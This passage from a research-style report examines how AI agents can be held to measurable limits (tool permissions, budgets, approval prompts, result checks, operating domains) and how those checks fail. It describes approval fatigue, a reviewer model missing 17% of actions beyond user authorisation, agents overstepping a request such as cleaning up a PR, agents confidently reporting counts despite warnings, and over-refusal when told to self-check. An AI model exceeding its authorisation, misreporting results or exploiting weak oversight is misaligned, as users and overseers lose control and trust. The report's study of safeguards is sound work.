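Until E happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can rule out the false one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the false one among the models it considers. Any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers, even if the designers don't know what E is.

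Being "sufficiently pessimistic" can require a β very close to 100%. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1% and c_E is 0.001. With β at 95%, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee would require a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which would raise the probability of the true model. Even then, the theorem protects only against first occurrences, so once the mentor has deleted a backup for a good reason, it no longer protects against the agent deleting one.

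### Why some agents must keep asking

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use the similarity between situations instead of world models. They object that the Bayesian approach requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered and the environment to be simple enough for the probabilities to be computed.

In this model, an agent faces T situations in a row. In each, it can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

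The paper first proves an impossibility result. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case as T grows. This means the agent can be almost certain to cause catastrophe even when the mentor is certain to avoid it.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and picks the safe action in each by an independent coin flip, so an answer in one section provides no information about the others. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. In the proof's construction, a wrong action causes catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 40,000 on average, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^−11.25, or 1 in 77,000.

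The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a learnable pattern. The positive theorem of Plaut and colleagues makes these assumptions:

- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn. (Formally, it has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if situations don't concentrate on a few points. Both measure how many different patterns of decisions the class can produce.)
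- The mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They call this local generalisation.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and S(x, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a. Local generalisation means that for some constant K and any two situations x and x′,

|S(x, m(x)) − S(x, m(x′))| ≤ K × distance(x, x′).

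The algorithm picks an action that fits the mentor's earlier answers and finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts. This trigger is close to a measured limit because it depends on a distance rather than the agent's confidence. The agent also asks at random from time to time to keep learning.

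Under the theorem, if n numbers describe each situation, total regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and the share of situations in which the agent asks approaches 0. The agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor, so it will be unsafe if the mentor is.

### Avoiding catastrophe while doing useful work

An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change its surroundings, which the 2024 paper left as an open question.

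They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading permanently to high rewards and the other to low rewards. An agent without help can't tell which is which until it is too late. They also criticise earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, for comparing the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current position. Under that comparison, an agent that has already taken the wrong action counts as successful, because the mentor couldn't do better from there. Cohen and Hutter's separate theorem about unprecedented events answers part of this criticism.

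Plaut and colleagues compare the total reward of an agent and a mentor that both start from the same place and each live with the consequences of their own actions. They keep the assumption of a learnable mentor and apply local generalisation to what happens next. In a given situation, the mentor's action from a similar one must lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next situation. They then show that both regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

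T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

again apart from constants and logarithms. Both therefore become negligible per step as T grows. Earlier results of this kind, such as Kosoy's from 2019, assumed a finite number of situations, so that an agent could eventually ask about all of them.

Growth that is only slightly slower than T still means a great many questions. Ignoring the constants, the bound gives these shares over a million steps:

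| Numbers describing each situation (n) | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With n = 10, the share would reach 10% only after 10²² steps. These are worst-case limits, not predictions, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them considerably. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

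### Do language-model agents meet the assumptions?

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee holds only if the agent's set of world models includes the true one. The set of all computable models is large enough to make this plausible, but no computer could evaluate them all. A language model has no explicit list of possible worlds with a probability for each. A developer could imitate pessimism by having the model predict several consequences of a command and assume the worst. But if the model has misread the task, its predictions may all miss the true consequence, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

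The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues depend on a usable measure of similarity. For language-model agents, software can turn any text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compute the distance between two lists, but this distance mostly reflects what the texts are about. Suppose the mentor once deleted a test database, and the agent is now asked to delete the live one. The two descriptions may differ by a single word, so the distance between them is small, but copying the mentor's action would destroy the live data.

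Plaut and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They argue that if the risk of cancer rises abruptly once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, a good encoding should place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest case it has asked about, not the encoding itself. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but whoever builds the distance measure must still know which small differences matter. They compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations and call that "a major open problem".

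Unstated requirements, like those in HiL-Bench, pose a deeper problem because two users could give an agent identical files and instructions but want different results. The agent observes no difference between the two situations, so no measure of similarity can distinguish them, even though the right actions differ. Plaut and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation.

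The theorems also make asking easier than it is in practice, because they assume a mentor who is always available and demonstrates the right action. The agent therefore never has to work out what to ask. Huang and colleagues found that models were much better at recognising that facts were missing than at naming them.

Conformal prediction comes closest to being usable by a company, because it needs only the model's confidence scores and labelled cases. It suits narrow, repetitive work. For example, a shop could label 400 past refund requests with the correct next action and use them to calibrate its agent. A general coding agent is much harder to calibrate, because its possible next steps don't fit into five options and next month's projects won't be random draws from last month's.

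Even the shop has to keep checking that new requests resemble the old ones. If it changes its refund policy, the agent may remain confident in an action that is now wrong, and a threshold based on last year's cases will let it proceed without asking. The human's answers won't reveal the problem, because the agent doesn't ask in these cases. Someone would have to review a random sample of the requests the agent handled alone, and recalibrate the agent whenever the policy or the underlying model changes.

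## Can an AI agent be given measurable limits like a vehicle's?

A confidence threshold can fail when a shop's refund policy changes, but a rule in the harness that blocks every refund above $100 still works, because it compares two numbers and doesn't depend on the model. Limits like this work well when the danger is visible in an action or a tool's result, but badly when the agent takes a permitted action that the user didn't want.

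### Four limits outside the model

| Type of limit | Quantity observed | Limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools and data | Tool name, its parameters, the site or account it would reach | A list written beforehand | A permitted tool used wrongly |
| Budgets | Money, steps or time used so far | A number | Mistakes that are cheap or quick |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Type of action | A list of actions that need a person's consent | Actions on the wrong list, and approvals given without reading |
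| Exact checks on tool results | Results of extra queries | A rule that every correct result obeys | Errors that obey the rule |

A list of permitted sites works even if someone deceives the agent. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that copies customer records from another system into Salesforce, a sales database. If the harness lets the agent reach only those two systems, an instruction hidden in a web page can't make it send the records anywhere else. Permissions can also depend on an agent's role. In drug discovery, according to *Mozi* (2026), an agent that searches the literature shouldn't be able to start expensive simulations or overwrite experimental data.

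The Salesforce agent can still copy the wrong phone number into the right record. One broad permission can also make the rest of the list pointless, because an agent that is allowed to run any Python program can do almost anything the computer permits.

A budget limits how much an agent can spend or how long it can run. It can stop a stuck agent late, as in the sqlparse run, and it is poor protection against an agent deleting the wrong database, which takes only one step.

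Approval rules usually work in a fixed order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a harness that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows harmless ones, and sends everything else to a person. Designers sort the actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) ranks twelve classes of action this way, from reading data to moving money and creating further agents. But the type of action is not the only risk, so an agent that reads freely on its own is not necessarily safer than one that drafts bank transfers for one-click approval.

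### Approval fatigue

An approval rule can trigger every time it should and still prevent little harm, because the person may approve without reading. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so these figures alone don't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they read some requests, although rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to refine it.

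A controlled test provides better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on code with Claude and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who click quickly also see more prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users.

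Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described similar habits, such as clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it more carefully might not have helped. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

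Many tools let users click "always allow" to reduce prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this silently widens what the agent may do. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, has a separate model review each risky action before the harness runs it. This reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. That rule is a measured limit because it counts blocks, but each block depends on a model's judgement.

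In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. A second model can replace a tired human reviewer, but it still has to infer what the user meant.

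### Results that look correct and aren't

The fourth type of limit concerns what a tool returns. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies silent failures in APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another. When a request fails, an API normally returns an error code, which the harness can easily detect. In a silent failure, it returns the code for success and a plausible but wrong result.

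They tested 15 public research APIs, and 11 failed silently in at least one of three ways:

- Ten ignored a filter with a slightly wrong name and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of molecules, returned 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225.
- Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a mistyped date.
- Six of the 14 they could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested, with no error.

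To measure how agents respond, Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 invented records and asked them questions such as how many tumour samples had passed quality control. The API returned only the count, so the agents couldn't inspect the records. They then introduced six kinds of fault that recurred on every call, so repeating a request gave the same wrong number. Seven open-weight models attempted 36 tasks twice under each fault and twice with no fault.

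Their system, SilentGuard, checks counts with simple arithmetic. If N is the count that the API returns, a correct API must satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose the catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 80 passed quality control and 40 didn't. A correct API returns 80 for the passed samples, 40 for the failed ones and 120 for all of them, so the first two counts add up to the third. An API that ignores the quality filter returns 120 for all three queries, so the counts don't add up. The harness sends the two extra queries itself and can run this check without being given the right answer.

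### What agents did with a warning

The team compared many ways of using such evidence. These are averages over the seven models:

| Method | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Checklist in the agent's instructions | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| The agent's own model reviews each call | 73.8% | 80.4% |
| Warning based on patterns in past results | 72.2% | 86.1% |
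| Second model sees the check's results and advises | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Warning from the check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Second model sees the check's results, harness blocks | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| SilentGuard: harness withholds the failed result | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The agents noticed the warnings but usually gave a number anyway. Their average stated confidence fell from 100% on tasks without a fault to 43% after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. With an earlier version of the check, they reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Similarly, the agent in the sqlparse run had the evidence and continued.

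Permission to answer "cannot be determined" helped a great deal, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from zero to 59% across models. A prompt that gave similar permission without the check's evidence left 73.3% of the answers wrong. Blocking also needed evidence, since 70.8% of the answers were wrong when the second model judged results without seeing the extra queries, even though the harness enforced its verdicts.

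SilentGuard repeats a failed call once. If the second call also fails, the harness removes the number from the result before the agent sees it. The harness then rejects any unverified count the agent gives. After two rejections, it answers in the agent's place, saying that the count can't be determined. Under this rule, no model answered wrongly more than 4% of the time.

The drop from 70.1% to 1.7% overstates the effect of enforcement alone, because SilentGuard also permits the agent to decline to give a number. A fairer comparison is with the agents that had both a warning and that permission, which gives a drop in wrong answers from 18.2% to 1.7%. Enforcement also makes the result depend much less on the choice of model.

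Three newer models showed the same weakness. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of the runs with a fault, more than the average open model. A warning reduced this to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, was still wrong in 63.2% of these runs with the warning. With SilentGuard, none of the three was wrong in more than 1.4%. When told to run the check themselves, the models gave few wrong answers but got only about 20% of the tasks without a fault right, compared with 92% normally, apparently because they refused to answer most of them.

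### The price of withholding a result

When a fault was present, SilentGuard gave no count in 95.8% of runs, so it rarely recovered the right number. It makes a silent failure visible, but a person then has to find the answer another way. If a fault affects one task in four, then by the study's estimates an unprotected agent answers 90 out of 100 tasks and gets about 22 of them wrong. With SilentGuard, it answers 67 and gets about two wrong. The user loses about three correct answers and avoids about 20 wrong ones.

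The check also misses faults that don't stop the counts from adding up. For example, a search for "tumour" might also count every record whose label starts with that word, such as "tumour-adjacent". The opposite search then leaves out the same records, so the two counts still add up. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finalizing the method, the harness reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

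Tests on nine real APIs suggest that an even simpler check can be useful. In these tests, the agent's documentation contained one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, but the harness did just as well when all it did was reject requests containing a parameter that wasn't on the API's published list. Most of the remaining errors involved services that put their filters inside a longer search string, which this check can't parse.

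### An operating domain for a bank's agent

These checks cover single actions and results, but Hsu and colleagues propose giving a whole agent an operational design domain (ODD), an idea borrowed from vehicles. Their draft comes from a group that includes the non-profit MLCommons and a former acting head of a US banking regulator. A bank would state that its agent works reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given domain, and with specified types of action and controls, and a test could prove that statement wrong.

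One example is an agent that reviews alerts about suspicious payments by retail customers. It may read case files, query transactions and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case or file a report with the authorities. Its domain includes structuring (splitting a sum into smaller payments to avoid attention) and rapid movement of money between accounts, but excludes laundering through trade, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. The bank's statement expires after a month, or sooner if the model, the tools or the controls change significantly.

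The harness can enforce much of this. It can read the customer type from a database field and withhold the tool for filing reports. However, Hsu and colleagues also write that an agent "should be able to recognize" when a request, observation or resource lies outside its domain, and then stop, refuse or escalate. This requires self-assessment, because no database field records whether a series of payments is structuring or laundering through trade, so the agent has to work that out from the payments. If it mistakes a trade scheme for structuring, it will recommend the wrong decision and also fail to escalate, because it will conclude that the case is inside its domain. Glare on a car's cameras can similarly impair both its driving and its ability to detect that it has left its operating limits.

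A separate classifier could make this decision instead of the agent. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a request falls within an agent's scope, so that the system can reject or redirect requests that don't. This makes the trigger somewhat independent of the agent, but the classifier still has to interpret the request. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes that when an agent leaves its domain, the system should restrict the agent's plan, put the agent in a safe state or bring in a human. The reliability of all three responses is limited by that of the component that detects when the agent has left its domain.

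Hsu and colleagues would test this ability with cases near and outside the domain, and the bank's claim would fail if the agent kept working after leaving the domain. These tests could measure coverage for the kinds of case the testers think of. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance but leave the list open-ended, and they don't say what share of outside cases an agent has to recognise.

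They also treat approval as measurable. If the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. A bank can check this by occasionally inserting wrong but harmless proposals and blocking them before they take effect. The share of these that staff reject is a direct estimate of their coverage.

### A refund agent with six limits

Suppose a shop gives its refund agent these limits (all figures are invented):

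- **Tools:** it may read orders, refund the original card, write to the customer and hand a case to staff.
- **Data:** it may see only the orders of the customer who is logged in.
- **Money:** it may refund up to $100 per order and $2,000 a day in total.
- **Steps:** after 30 tool calls, the case goes to staff.
- **Results:** after each refund, the harness reads the payment record. It confirms the refund to the customer only if the order and amount match.
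- **Confidence:** before each refund, the agent estimates the chance that it has understood the request. Below 80%, it must ask the customer.

If a question costs the shop $2 and a misunderstanding costs $10, the basic rule for when to ask sets the last threshold at 1 − 2/10 = 80%. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) similarly combine fixed rules with escalation at low confidence for an agent that answers customers' emails, but they haven't tested this design.

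A customer wants to return a coffee machine that cost $340. The agent is 97% sure that it has understood the request, and it is right. When it calls the refund tool, the harness sends the case to staff because $340 is over the $100 limit. Splitting the refund into four payments of $85 wouldn't avoid this, because the limit applies to the whole order. The rule works whatever the agent believes, but it also sends staff many large refunds that the agent would have handled correctly.

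**An error can look like success.** Suppose a customer returns a $45 lamp and the refund service replies "accepted", but a fault stops it from creating the payment. An agent without the harness would tell the customer that the money is on its way, as many of the retail agents in Advani's study did. The harness reads the payment record, finds no refund and sends the case to staff. It shouldn't send the refund again, because the first one might only be delayed and the customer could be paid twice. Dip and colleagues list reading back what a tool has written among their exact checks, but they didn't test it. The check would miss a fault that creates the record without moving the money.

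A customer writes, "The jacket is too small and the wedding is on Saturday. Can you sort it out?" She wants a larger size. A $60 refund would be within every limit and match the payment record, so only the confidence threshold can stop the agent from issuing it. If the agent estimates a 70% chance that it understood her, it asks whether she would prefer an exchange, but if it estimates 90%, it issues the refund and she has no jacket for the wedding.

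| Limit | $340 refund | Refund that never happened | Unwanted refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Money | **Stops it** | Passes | Passes |
| Steps | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Results | Not reached | **Catches it** | Passes |
| Confidence | Passes | Passes | Catches it only if the agent is unsure |

If the agent's confidence estimates were as weak as those in the coding tests, the threshold would miss many of the unwanted refunds or interrupt many of the good ones.

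The shop could do better by having the harness show the customer a prompt: "Refund $60 for the jacket and close the order?" This is an approval rule, but the approver is the one person who knows what she wanted, and she sees one prompt instead of hundreds. She can catch a mistake, just as telecom customers could correct an agent by looking at their own phones. Some customers will still click "yes" without reading.

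### Situations that nobody can list

The main objection to measured limits is that people use agents for work whose conditions they can't list. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends language-model agents for this kind of work, and finds conventional rule-based control more reliable and efficient for simple, repetitive tasks. If the shop could list every message a customer might write and the right response to each, it wouldn't need a language model. A permission set in advance also may not fit a later context, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work.

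A harness can limit the consequences of an agent's actions without a list of the situations the agent might face. Customers can phrase a request in endless ways, but the refund agent can change the shop's accounts only through the refund tool, so the $100 limit covers even messages that nobody foresaw. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar approach on philosophical grounds, arguing that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent. It proposes that people set the agent's limits and conditions for escalation beforehand, inspect the results afterwards and then revise the limits.

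Refusing an action is usually safer than stopping a car on a motorway, since a refused payment leaves the money where it is. But an agent can leave work half finished, for example by cancelling an order and then reaching a limit before it issues the refund. The harness needs a way to reverse the first step or alert someone to complete the second.

This reply is strongest for actions whose harm the harness can measure. It can measure a refund by its amount, but no number shows whether an email reveals a secret or offends a customer. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that answers its owner's correspondence and whose many small actions can add up to serious harm. Permissions that are safe separately can also become unsafe when several agents combine them. One agent might look up a customer's details, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it, so the limits have to cover the whole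 group.

Evidence that such controls work is weakest for agents with the most power. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and IT systems, found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for those that change configurations. The survey recommends tying each level of autonomy to a list of tools for reading and for writing, with checks that the agent can't bypass and a way to undo changes.

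Limits on consequences also don't reveal failures that stay within them. Suppose the shop's agent issues 40 refunds a day, averaging $45, and two of them are unwanted. The daily total is $1,800, so the $2,000 limit never triggers an alert. If nobody notices for 60 days, as in the longest failure Wu documented, the agent will have issued 120 unwanted refunds worth $5,400.
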